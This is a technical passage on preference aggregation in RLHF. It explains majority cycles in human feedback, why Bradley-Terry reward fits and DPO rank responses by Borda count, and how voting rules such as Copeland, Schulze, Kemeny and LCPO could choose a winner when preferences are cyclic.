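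Feedback data can have a cyclic remainder without a majority cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which A beats both B and C by one unit of log-odds and B beats C by five. The majorities give a consistent order of A, B, C, but the leads add up to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 around the circle, and the cyclic part is 31% of the total. Scores cannot fit these data because the sizes of the majorities conflict, even though their directions agree. For three responses with equal numbers of comparisons, a cyclic share above two-thirds guarantees a majority cycle and a share below one-third rules it out. Between those values, the developer has to check the directions of the majorities.

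Xing attributes such remainders to attention. A large difference that is hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error, can produce a near-even vote, while a small but obvious difference produces a lopsided one. If annotators pay different amounts of attention to different pairs, there may be no set of scores that fits their votes, even when they all have the same values. When attention is the only distortion, each majority still favours the better response, so no majority cycle appears. But a habit such as favouring longer answers can reverse a majority and create a cycle.

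### Cycle rates among responses to the same prompt

The most direct measurement of majority cycles comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), which studied preferences between images. Ten professional designers, split into two panels of five, each compared every pair of images that four image generators had made for the same prompt. The panels judged the images on nine criteria, with a separate set of 80 prompts for each. The released data contain no circular choices by any single designer, so the cycles came from combining the designers' rankings.

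When five people rank four items at random, their majority preferences contain a cycle 21.1% of the time. For further comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew samples of the same size from three existing datasets: sushi preferences, film ratings from MovieLens, and HPSv2, in which annotators ranked generated images.

| What people judged | Panels with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
| Overall preference (both panels of designers) | 15.0% |
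| Spatial accuracy | 15.0% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Colour harmony | 13.8% |
| Mood and tone | 12.5% |
| Colour accuracy | 11.3% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Visual hierarchy | 8.7% |
| Quality of the typography | 7.5% |
| Correct rendering of the requested text | 6.2% |
| Pictures from the four best generators (HPSv2) | 6.0% |

Across the nine criteria, 84 of 720 panels (11.7%) had a cycle. All nine rates were below the null rate of 21.1%, significantly so for visual hierarchy, colour accuracy and the two typography criteria. With 80 prompts per criterion, a rate of 15% is not clearly different from 21.1%. Cycles were rarest on text rendering, which designers could check against the prompt, but spatial accuracy, which they could also check, had one of the highest rates.

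Zhu and colleagues plausibly conclude that the designers share a weak common order, but their conclusion that the low rates rule out factions goes too far. Two factions with opposite rankings never produce a cycle on a panel of five, because at least three members must share a ranking. If four designers had one ranking and the fifth had the reverse, the average correlation between their rankings would be 0.2, within the range of 0.10 to 0.22 that Zhu and colleagues measured. Each panel did have one designer who disagreed with the others on most criteria. The results are evidence against three factions of similar size whose rankings are rotations of one another, as in the medical example.

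It is also unclear whether any of the observed cycles are real. Zhu and colleagues compared their cycle rates with those of random rankings, but not with those of simulated designers who share one ranking and sometimes make mistakes. A panel of five is too small to confirm a cycle on any one prompt, so all 84 could be sampling noise. The participants were designers from one platform judging images, and they may agree more or less often than ordinary users judging text.

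### Cycles among models

Larger datasets exist for comparisons of whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a prompt, receive answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Xing started with 57,477 of these votes, dropped ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds. Because noise alone produces some cyclic part, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated the votes from it 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

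The misfit between the votes and a single score per model is therefore statistically significant but small. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, against about 0.08 bits in the medical example. Correcting for noise reduces the Arena figure to roughly 0.0013 bits. Xing's result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200 instead of 100. It weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side, and loses significance when sparsely compared pairs are included.

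No individual cycle stands out in Xing's data. The most extreme three-model circuit was three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable given the number of circuits. But the small overall share doesn't rule out majority cycles, because large gaps between strong and weak models make up most of the total and can hide a cycle among models of similar quality.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines seven matrices of human votes on models that generate text, images or video, analyse images or search the web. Four contain a cycle, but all seven have a Condorcet winner. In one of the image-generation matrices, the Condorcet winner beats each of the other seven models with between 60% and 74% of the votes. Among those seven, model B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. In a matrix of votes on image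 analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats all three.

These cycles are harmless because they lie below a winner. They may not be real cycles, because confirming a 51% majority takes about 15,500 votes. Leaving out a model can remove a winner or create one. For four of the matrices, Gharat and colleagues kept only models with public prices. For the other three, they kept sets of models in which every pair had at least one comparison, but a pair with only one vote has a share of 0% or 100%. Their finding is evidence that Condorcet winners are common among selected models, some with comfortable margins, but it does not show how often the best available models would form a cycle.

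Neither study shows whether people disagree about responses to the same prompt. Suppose three models answer equal numbers of medical, legal and coding questions, and everyone agrees on every ranking. On medical questions the order is X over Y over Z, on legal questions Y over Z over X, and on coding questions Z over X over Y. Each prompt has a unanimous winner, but in the pooled votes X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with two-thirds of the votes. Pooling can also hide cycles. If one prompt has a cycle and another has the same cycle in reverse, with the same vote counts, the pooled shares are all 50%. Xing notes that the cyclic part in the Arena votes could come from pooling over prompts and annotators instead of from attention.

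### Cycles among stakeholder groups

No published study appears to measure how often stakeholder groups form a majority cycle over responses to the same prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states as a known fact, not as a measured result, that human preferences contain cycles. Liu and colleagues cite a case in real-world data, but their source is from 2001, long before language models were trained on human feedback. The theoretical probabilities in the previous section rest on assumed distributions of opinion, and cycles in the verdicts of AI judges are evidence about the judges rather than the stakeholder groups.

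The gap comes from the limits of the available data. PRISM has a diverse set of annotators but only one per prompt, and the Arena votes pool different prompts. The data from *TASTE* have the right structure, but the annotators were all designers and the panels were small. For text, Community Alignment comes closest to a suitable dataset, with at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Where annotators compared three or more responses, researchers could estimate how often cycles appear and compare that rate with the rate among simulated annotators. They could also check whether any excess comes from prompts on which groups disagree.

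Small panels judging images produce cycles on roughly 6% to 15% of prompts, which is fewer than random rankings would produce and may be no more than noise. Votes on models fit a single score closely but not exactly, and the selected sets of models have a clear best one. None of these studies confirms a cycle among the best responses to a prompt in a large population, and none covers questions that divide people into three or more groups with firm and different priorities, where a cycle is most likely. A developer with such questions can't rely on the low rates found elsewhere and needs to run the test with about 150 annotators per pair.

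## Fitting one reward score to cyclic feedback

Developers usually fit a reward model even if they have found a cycle in their feedback or never tested for one. The model still gives every response a score, so one response normally scores highest. The top-scoring response depends on the sizes of the majorities, how often annotators compared each pair, and how the developers turned the answers into labels.

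### What the Bradley-Terry loss does with a cycle

The Bradley-Terry loss adds up one term for every comparison. If an annotator preferred response y to response z, the term is

log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The loss term for a vote preferring y to z is close to zero when y scores far above z, and it grows as y's score falls relative to z's. Training minimizes the sum of these terms. With only two responses, the sum is smallest when the difference between their scores equals the log-odds of the vote, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who prefer y.

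In a cycle, no set of scores can match all of these targets. The log-odds in the medical example add up to 2.123 around the cycle, but score differences must add up to zero, as the previous section showed. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the loss is smallest when A scores about 0.07, B about 0.13 and C about −0.20.

| Link | Share in the data | Log-odds in the data | Fitted difference | Fitted share |
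|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 0.619 | −0.067 | 48.3% |
| B over C | 75% | 1.099 | 0.336 | 58.3% |
| C over A | 60% | 0.405 | −0.269 | 43.3% |
| Total | | 2.123 | 0 | |

The fitted scores understate every majority by 16.7 points and reverse two of the three. B gets the highest score, although 65% of people prefer A to B.

### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda count

B wins because it has the highest Borda count, and with equal numbers of comparisons this is true of every Bradley-Terry fit. Let P(y beats z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A small increase in r(y) changes the loss in proportion to the sum, over all the other responses z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z). At the minimum this sum is zero, so for every response y

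Σ P(y beats z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda count, the sum of its win rates against the other responses. Adding ½ to both sides accounts for y's comparison with itself, since σ(0) = ½, and makes the right side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. Every term of f increases with t, so one response has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score.

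In the medical example, A's Borda count is 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05, B's is 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 and C's is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. The fit misses every majority by the same amount because each response's fitted wins must add up to its actual wins. If the fit gives A too few wins against B, it must give A too many against C by the same amount.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought this result to RLHF in 2023. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry later found it independently.

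Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. B is a reasonable compromise because 25% of people rank it last, compared with 35% for A and 40% for C. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic criticism that the rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The compromise can also beat a response that most people want. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green.

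| | Beats red | Beats green | Beats blue | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 votes | 2 votes | 7 |
| Blue | 3 votes | 3 votes | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 votes | – | 2 votes | 2 |

Red gets the highest score even though there is no cycle and blue is both the Condorcet winner and the first choice of three of the five people. The fitted scores imply that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% actually prefer blue to red.

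Red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people, which is an argument for the Borda count. But red leads only because green is included, and nobody prefers green to red. If the developers remove green from the data, blue wins by 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. In practice, the set of responses depends on what a language model happened to write, so it is a poor basis for overruling a majority.

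### How the choice of comparisons decides the winner

The Borda result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often. If they never compare one of the three pairs, the other two cannot be inconsistent, so the scores fit them exactly. The winner then depends on which pair is missing. The table also gives the share that the fitted scores predict for the missing pair.

| Missing pair | Fitted scores | First place | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual share |
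|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A 0.78, B 0.16, C −0.94 | A | 85% prefer A to C | 40% |
| A and B | B 0.87, C −0.23, A −0.64 | B | 82% prefer B to A | 35% |
| B and C | C 0.48, A 0.07, B −0.55 | C | 74% prefer C to B | 25% |

In each case the training loss reaches the lowest value the data allow, so the developers would see no sign during training that the reward model predicts the wrong preference with high confidence for the pair nobody compared. Pásztor and colleagues treat this sensitivity to the dataset as a central weakness of RLHF.

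The winner can change even when annotators compare every pair. If they compare C with A less than three-quarters as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A overtakes B. For example, with 150 comparisons of A with B and 150 of B with C, A overtakes B when there are 112 or fewer of C with A.

The mix of responses has a similar effect. Developers often draw both responses in a comparison from a language model, so common responses appear in more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for this case: the fit ranks each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn one. In the medical example, that gives these winners:

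- A comes first if C makes up less than 30% of the responses and B more than 20%.
- B comes first if C makes up more than 30% and A less than 50%.
- C comes first if A makes up more than 50% and B less than 20%.

B wins when the shares are equal, but C's share of 33% is only just above the threshold. If the model writes A 80% of the time, B 8% and C 12%, C wins because it is compared mostly with A, which it beats. In the colour example, red overtakes blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses. Near-duplicates of a response, called clones, can change the result in the same way.

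If every pair of responses has been compared at least once, developers can correct for unequal numbers of comparisons by weighting them so that every pair counts equally. The result then does not depend on how often the language model produced each response. Developers still have to choose which responses to include, and in the colour example the winner depends on that choice.

### What optimisation does with small score differences

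The scores in the medical example are close together, but reinforcement learning can turn them into a near-certain choice. With the KL penalty τ, the best policy gives response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives y. B leads A by 0.067, so training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.067/τ). The table uses the scores from equal numbers of comparisons and shows how often the trained model gives A, B and C from two different starting points.

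| Penalty τ | Start: A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | Start: A 80%, B 8%, C 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 35%, B 38%, C 27% | A 82%, B 9%, C 9% |
| 0.1 | A 33%, B 65%, C 2% | A 83%, B 16%, C 1% |
| 0.01 | A under 1%, B over 99%, C under 1% | A 1%, B 99%, C under 1% |

With a small penalty, the Borda count decides the outcome, and the trained model nearly always gives a response even though 65% of people prefer A to it. As the penalty grows, the starting model gains influence until it mostly decides the outcome. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to a compromise between the two because the starting model is not guaranteed to match human preferences. Developers therefore cannot rely on the penalty to prevent an arbitrary winner, because it replaces the Borda winner with whatever the model was already likely to write.

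Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation magnifies aggregation errors that look minor when the reward model is trained. When Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, they tried penalties of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the smallest worked best. Reward models differ in scale, and real training stops before the theoretical optimum, so the figures in the table are not predictions for any particular model.

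B's lead of 0.067 is also too small to measure reliably. If 150 annotators drawn at random from the population each judge all three pairs, A has a higher Borda count than B in about 30% of samples. With τ at 0.01, the trained model would almost always produce A after most of those samples and B after most of the others. When the three groups are exactly equal, all three responses have the same Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that random variation in training would then give one response a slightly higher reward, and optimisation would favour it for no good reason.

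### One label per pair

If RLHF can fail to give the highest score to a Condorcet winner, its practical success needs explaining. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers collect labels removes the problem. The paper assumes that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses, since a second label would double the cost. It proves that the reward model then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one, and reproduces the whole majority order if that order has no cycles.

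The proof uses the Borda argument. With one label per pair, every share is 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda count is the number of rivals it beats. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it has the highest count.

Xiao and colleagues' argument uses the scores at which the loss stops changing, but no such scores exist if one response wins all its comparisons, because raising the winner's score always reduces the loss a little further. A small repair is to add a slight penalty for large scores, which produces a finite fit. The proof then holds with the same ranking.

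The more serious limitation is that "majority" here means the one label each pair receives. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the medical example, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%, B with probability 0.35 × 0.75 = 26.25%, and C with probability 0.60 × 0.25 = 15%. In the remaining 32.75% of cases, the labels form a cycle, so each response wins once and the reward model gives all three the same score. The theorem holds in every case, but which case occurs depends on who happened to label each pair.

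The guarantee also does not ensure that a real Condorcet winner ranks first. In the colour example with one label per pair, blue wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Red wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%, because everybody prefers it to green. The labels form a cycle in the other 24% of cases. Red therefore ranks first more often than blue, although blue is the population's Condorcet winner.

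Xiao and colleagues motivate their assumption with OpenAI's published procedure, in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. They allow cyclic labels because they know of no rule requiring a labeller to give a strict ranking. If labellers give strict rankings, one person's labels cannot form a cycle, and the Condorcet winner is that person's favourite. In the medical example, the winner would be A with probability 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%.

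The theorem also assumes that scores can be fitted independently for each prompt, but a real reward model shares parameters across prompts. If it cannot distinguish a thousand medical questions that differ only in wording, it fits their single labels together. Those labels add up to shares close to 65%, 75% and 60%, so the fitted scores again follow the Borda count. The theorem therefore does not explain why RLHF works well in practice. A simpler explanation is that annotators agree on most prompts, in which case the Borda count and pairwise majority usually pick the same response.

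### Majority-vote labels and the Copeland rule

Xiao and colleagues also propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them, before training, with a single label for the majority's choice. Every share again becomes 0% or 100%, and by the same proof, the reward model ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat by majority. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule. It is Condorcet-consistent, meaning it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already take majority votes this way, treating the minority's labels as noise.

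In the colour example, blue now has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue gets the highest score. When the population has a Condorcet winner, this method improves on the ordinary fit.

In the medical example, A, B and C have one win each, and the fit gives all three a score of zero. The policy then keeps the starting model's probabilities for the three responses, so a model that began by giving A 80% of the time still does. Equal scores are arguably less misleading than B's narrow Borda lead, because they don't single out a best response. But they leave the outcome dependent on the starting model. Other Condorcet-consistent rules use the sizes of the majorities to choose within a cycle.

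The Copeland rule ignores the size of each majority, so a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. With a small panel, a close vote can easily produce the wrong result, and the label does not show how close it was. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more annotators. With a single annotator per pair, it is identical to ordinary RLHF.

### What changes when responses share a representation

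So far, the fit could adjust each response's score independently. A real reward model instead computes the score from an embedding, or representation, which is a list of numbers it derives from the prompt and response. Responses with similar embeddings get similar scores, which lets the model score responses outside its training data but also limits how well it can fit the comparisons.

When the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, it can lose even the simplest property of the Borda count, that a response everyone prefers to another gets the higher score. Suppose the score is proportional to the length of the answer, and everyone prefers ten sentences to eleven and either to an empty reply. A positive weight on length gets both comparisons with the empty reply right by a wide margin and the comparison between ten and eleven sentences wrong by a small margin. The fit therefore chooses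 a positive weight and scores eleven sentences above ten, against a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-authors showing that such failures are possible for a broad class of losses when the score is limited in this way.

A richer embedding would fix this example, but it also lets the model see disagreements that a coarser one hides. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the loss to show both effects. They start with the excess loss, which is the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal model that knows the exact share for every pair. They then prove that it has exactly two parts:

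- The embedding loss is the cost of treating different responses as if they were the same. It compares the true shares with the average shares among responses that the embedding cannot tell apart.
- The agreement cost is the cost of fitting those average shares with a single score for each embedding.

In the medical example, if the embedding cannot tell the responses apart, every vote looks 50–50, and equal scores fit perfectly. If it separates only C from the other two, the votes involving C merge into one, in which A and B beat C with an average of 57.5%, and a single score difference fits that too. The cycle appears only when the embedding separates all three responses. The table gives the lowest possible loss in each case, in bits per comparison.

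| What the embedding can tell apart | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |
| C from A and B | 0.084 | 0 | 0.084 |
| All three | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a richer embedding, the total loss barely changes, but nearly all the loss that was due to information missing from the model's input is instead due to conflicting feedback that the model cannot fit.

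Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P.

Here e is the average squared difference between the true shares and the shares visible through the embedding. P is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a visible cycle in which every majority is at least ½ + δ, multiplied by a weight of at most ¼ that is smaller when one of the majorities is lopsided. The number ℓ is the log-odds of a majority of exactly ½ + δ. As the embedding becomes richer, e cannot increase and the guaranteed minimum for P cannot decrease. The bound proves that a cycle makes some loss unavoidable, but it is loose. In the medical example with δ = 0.1, it guarantees only about 9% of the actual loss.

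Dong and colleagues assume in their theory that a larger embedding keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes. Any scores available with the smaller embedding are then also available with the larger one, so the lowest possible total cannot rise as the embedding grows, and in the table it falls at every step. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal, but if the total does rise with a larger embedding, the rise must have another cause, such as training that stops short of the best fit.

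Their experiments used simulated annotators and three real datasets: Jester, in which people rated jokes; Sushi, in which they ranked types of sushi; and MT-Bench, in which they compared answers from language models. For the real data, they embedded the items with pretrained language encoders, grouped items whose embeddings were indistinguishable, and fitted one score per group. As the embedding dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every dataset. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

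The results support the claim that richer embeddings expose more conflict. They are weaker evidence for a best intermediate size because, under the theory, performance cannot worsen past that size when the fit is exact and larger embeddings keep the distinctions that smaller ones make. The agreement cost does not count majority cycles, because it can be positive when there are none, as in Xing's example. Some of the cost may be sampling noise, and Dong and colleagues report no simulation that would show how much.

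They also studied what happens when developers alternate between training the reward model and shifting the responses towards higher scores. Neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the process can settle only where all the responses still in use have the same reward. In ten-round simulations, the total excess loss increased. A larger reward model can remove the embedding loss but cannot resolve a cycle in the population. If the loss stops improving as the model grows, the cause may be real disagreement, which the cycle test in the previous section can check for.

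### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and co-authors in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the score r(y) with

λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives y and λ plays the same role as τ. The model's change in log-probability therefore serves as an implicit reward.

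DPO has the same problems as the reward model. The differences between its implicit rewards also add up to zero around a cycle, so they cannot match cyclic majorities. If annotators compare every pair equally often and training reaches the optimum, the Borda winner's probability grows by the largest factor. With the same data and λ = τ, DPO and RLHF end with the same relative probabilities for A, B and C. Leaving out a pair changes the winner in the same way as for the reward model, and majority-vote labels again lead to the Copeland rule.

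Dong and colleagues extend their split of the loss to DPO. Because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, its implicit reward is a sum of contributions from the tokens. They show that this adds no further restriction if the embedding records enough about how each response begins. Their lower bound for DPO has 8e in place of 2e, which cannot be right in general. If the true share is 50% and the embedding shows 40%, the loss is about 0.02, whereas 8e would be 0.08. The original bound of 2e does hold. For their DPO experiments, they kept the trained model fixed and analysed its implicit rewards at different embedding sizes, so the results do not show how DPO would perform with a richer representation.

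## Voting rules that pick one winner despite a cycle

Majority-vote labels give the three medical responses equal scores, so the choice depends on the starting model. Other voting rules also use the sizes of the majorities, and most of them choose A.

### How each rule treats the medical example

Minimax picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. A loses to C with 60% against it, B loses to A with 65%, and C loses to B with 75%, so A wins.

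Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It keeps B over C (75%) and A over B (65%). Together these put A above C, so the rule drops C over A (60%) and returns the order A, B, C.

The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, called paths. A path is as strong as the weakest majority in it. X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.

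| Pair | Strongest path from the first | Strongest path from the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A over B: 65% | B over C (75%), C over A (60%): 60% | A above B |
| A and C | A over B (65%), B over C (75%): 65% | C over A: 60% | A above C |
| B and C | B over C: 75% | C over A (60%), A over B (65%): 60% | B above C |

C beats A directly, but A's path to C through B is stronger than that majority, so A still ranks above C.

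The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny published in 1959, picks the ranking that disagrees least with people's own rankings. It counts one disagreement each time a person orders a pair the other way. For every 100 people in the medical example, the six possible rankings have these totals:

| Ranking | Disagreements per 100 people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 + 25 + 60 = 120 |
| B, C, A | 25 + 40 + 65 = 130 |
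| C, A, B | 40 + 35 + 75 = 150 |
| B, A, C | 65 + 60 + 25 = 150 |
| A, C, B | 60 + 75 + 35 = 170 |
| C, B, A | 75 + 65 + 40 = 180 |

All four rules discard the weakest majority, C over A, and they agree on every three-response cycle whose majorities differ in size. The Copeland rule ties all three responses because each has one win. The Borda count chooses B, whose average rank is 1.90, compared with 1.95 for A and 2.15 for C.

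Every rule here therefore returns an outcome, apart from ties, but no rule can return a majority-stable one. If the model gives A, 60% of people would rather have C. Any response the developer chooses goes against some majority, and choosing A goes against the smallest one. The winner also depends on the losing responses. If the language model had never written B, only A and C would be compared, and every one of these rules would choose C.

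### Four responses can split the rules

The agreement on A can end when a fourth response is added to the cycle. Suppose response E summarises the benefits and harms in two sentences and suggests discussing the test with a doctor. Everyone ranks E second or third, and nobody changes their order of A, B and C.

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20% | A, B, E, C |
| 20% | A, E, B, C |
| 35% | B, E, C, A |
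| 18% | C, E, A, B |
| 7% | C, A, E, B |

The old cycle remains. E beats C with 75% and A with 53%, but loses to B, which gets 55%. Minimax now chooses E, because E's only defeat is smaller than the largest defeat of any other option. Schulze also chooses E. The path from E to A through C has a strength of 60%, while the path from A back to E through B has a strength of 55%.

Ranked pairs still chooses A. It drops C over A before it reaches the smaller majorities, then keeps B over E and drops E over A. Kemeny also chooses A, with the order A, B, E, C. That order overrules two majorities whose leads total 26 points, compared with 30 points for the best order with E on top. Borda chooses E, and Copeland ties B and E with two wins each.

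E is a reasonable compromise, but minimax can also choose a response that loses to all the others. If F replaces E, and 45% of each group ranks F first while the other 55% ranks it last, then A, B and C each beat F with 55%. That is a smaller defeat than A's 60%, so minimax chooses F. Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny do not, because they always choose from the Smith set. A developer who prefers minimax can avoid this problem by finding the Smith set first and applying minimax only to its members.

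### The case for each choice

Minimax suits a developer who cares most about how many users would object to the answer. A is also the closest of the three to being a Condorcet winner. It would become one if just over 10% of the population switched from preferring C to preferring A, while B would need a switch of more than 15% and C more than 25%.

Kemeny's rule returns the best overall ranking rather than the best winner. H. Peyton Young showed in 1988 that if one correct order exists and each person judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, then Kemeny's ranking is the one most likely to be correct. That is a good reason to use the rule when annotators disagree because they make mistakes, but it doesn't apply to the medical example, where the groups want different things. The lower places in the ranking also matter little if training concentrates on the top response.

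The mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda against rules based on pairwise majorities by arguing that perfectly balanced opinions should cancel out. In the medical example, 25 percentage points from each group together rank every response first, second and last equally often, so these 75% of the population give no reason to favour any response. Of the remaining 25 points, 15 rank A, B, C and 10 rank B, C, A, so a majority of the remainder prefers A to both B and C.

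Adding ten points for each of the three opposite rankings (A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C) to that remainder changes the Condorcet winner to B, even though these opinions are just as balanced. B now beats A by 30 to 25 and C by 35 to 20. Borda chooses B throughout, because balanced opinions add the same amount to every response's count.

The same remainder also shows the drawback of Borda seen in the colour example, since Borda chooses B even though 60% of people put A first. Any Condorcet-consistent rule would choose A here, but that guarantee no longer applies once there is a cycle. The choice then depends on whether it matters more to keep the objecting majority small, which favours A (60% against A, 65% against B), or to give people a better average rank, which favours B. The average ranks differ by only 0.05, so the argument for B is weak in this example.

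### From a ranking to a reward model

Suppose the developers choose the order A, B, C. If the reward model could assign any score to any response, the developers could relabel every pair to match that order and train as usual. But a real reward model computes its scores from features, so it may be unable to produce some orders.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study this restriction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, using a model they call linear social choice. The reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, and they assume that each voter also ranks responses by such a sum, with their own weights. If the only feature were how directive a response is, the medical responses would lie on a line, and a linear reward could produce only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, so Group 3's ranking would be impossible. With two features, a linear reward can produce all six orders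 if the three responses do not lie on a line.

Ge and colleagues require two properties, or axioms, of a method for learning the reward:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one response to another, the reward must rank it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if a single order agrees with every pairwise majority, and some set of weights produces that order, the reward must produce it.

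When majorities form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, so the second axiom places no constraint on the reward, even if one response beats all the others. In the earlier table, response 4 beats three responses that form a cycle, yet a reward could rank response 4 last without violating the axiom. Developers who care about such cases also need Condorcet consistency.

A fitted linear reward can override a unanimous preference, as the previous section noted, and Ge and colleagues prove that it can also violate pairwise majority consistency. Their counterexample has six responses in three near-identical pairs. Two blocs of voters rank the responses in opposite orders, except that everyone prefers c′ to its neighbour c. The best-fitting weights still put c above c′. There is no cycle, and every pair counts equally, so the failure comes from restricting the reward to a weighted sum. A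 later section explains the geometry. The theorem doesn't establish how common such failures are.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width above one with bounded parameters. Their polynomial construction uses more responses as the degree rises, with eight for degree two. They also show that the Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimous preferences when there are three responses that do not lie on a line and the comparisons are complete. The medical example therefore avoids this particular problem if the features separate its responses well enough.

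### Repairing Copeland for linear rewards

Training on majority labels, as in the previous section, restores pairwise majority consistency in the linear model, but it cannot restore Pareto optimality because the labels do not show which votes were unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality on some data.

Their repair, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO), adds the unanimous preferences back as constraints. It gives first place to the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights can rank first while respecting every unanimous preference. It then fills second place in the same way, and so on. Checking whether such weights exist is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. LCPO satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a response first if most voters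 do, and keeps a winner in first place if some voters move it up.

In the medical example, LCPO can rank any of A, B and C first, because each has one win and the rule breaks ties arbitrarily. It still ranks the response with the invented statistic below all three, because everyone ranks that response last.

Even that protection depends on annotators making few mistakes. If ten annotators all truly prefer one response but each makes a mistake 10% of the time, their votes are unanimous only 35% of the time. Developers could lower the threshold from unanimity to, say, 90% agreement, but then the proof that suitable weights always exist would no longer apply, because it relies on each voter's own ranking satisfying every unanimous constraint. Hollender and Kraiczy similarly point out that these axioms matter more for a constitution with a few principles than for a large pool of raters, who rarely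 all agree.

### Dropping majorities and solving one linear programme

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds a correction, called slack, to each response's linear score, so that any order becomes possible without assuming that a linear reward can satisfy the axioms. A linear programme then finds the weights that need the least total slack while keeping the preferred response ahead by at least a fixed margin for each unanimous or majority preference.

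A cycle makes these constraints contradictory. The simplest remedy is to drop all the majority constraints whenever there is a cycle anywhere and keep only the unanimous ones. This satisfies both axioms, but Nasipuri and colleagues show by example that it can miss a Condorcet winner, for the reason given above. They therefore drop only some of the majorities, using an ordering method from 2010 that they call CopperSmith:

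1. Count how many majority votes each response loses.
2. Put the responses in order, starting with the fewest losses.
3. Drop every majority that favours a later response over an earlier one.

A Condorcet winner has no losses, so the method ranks it first and keeps all its majorities. If every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred one has fewer losses, so the method never drops a unanimous preference. The resulting scores satisfy both axioms and Condorcet consistency for any features and any voters.

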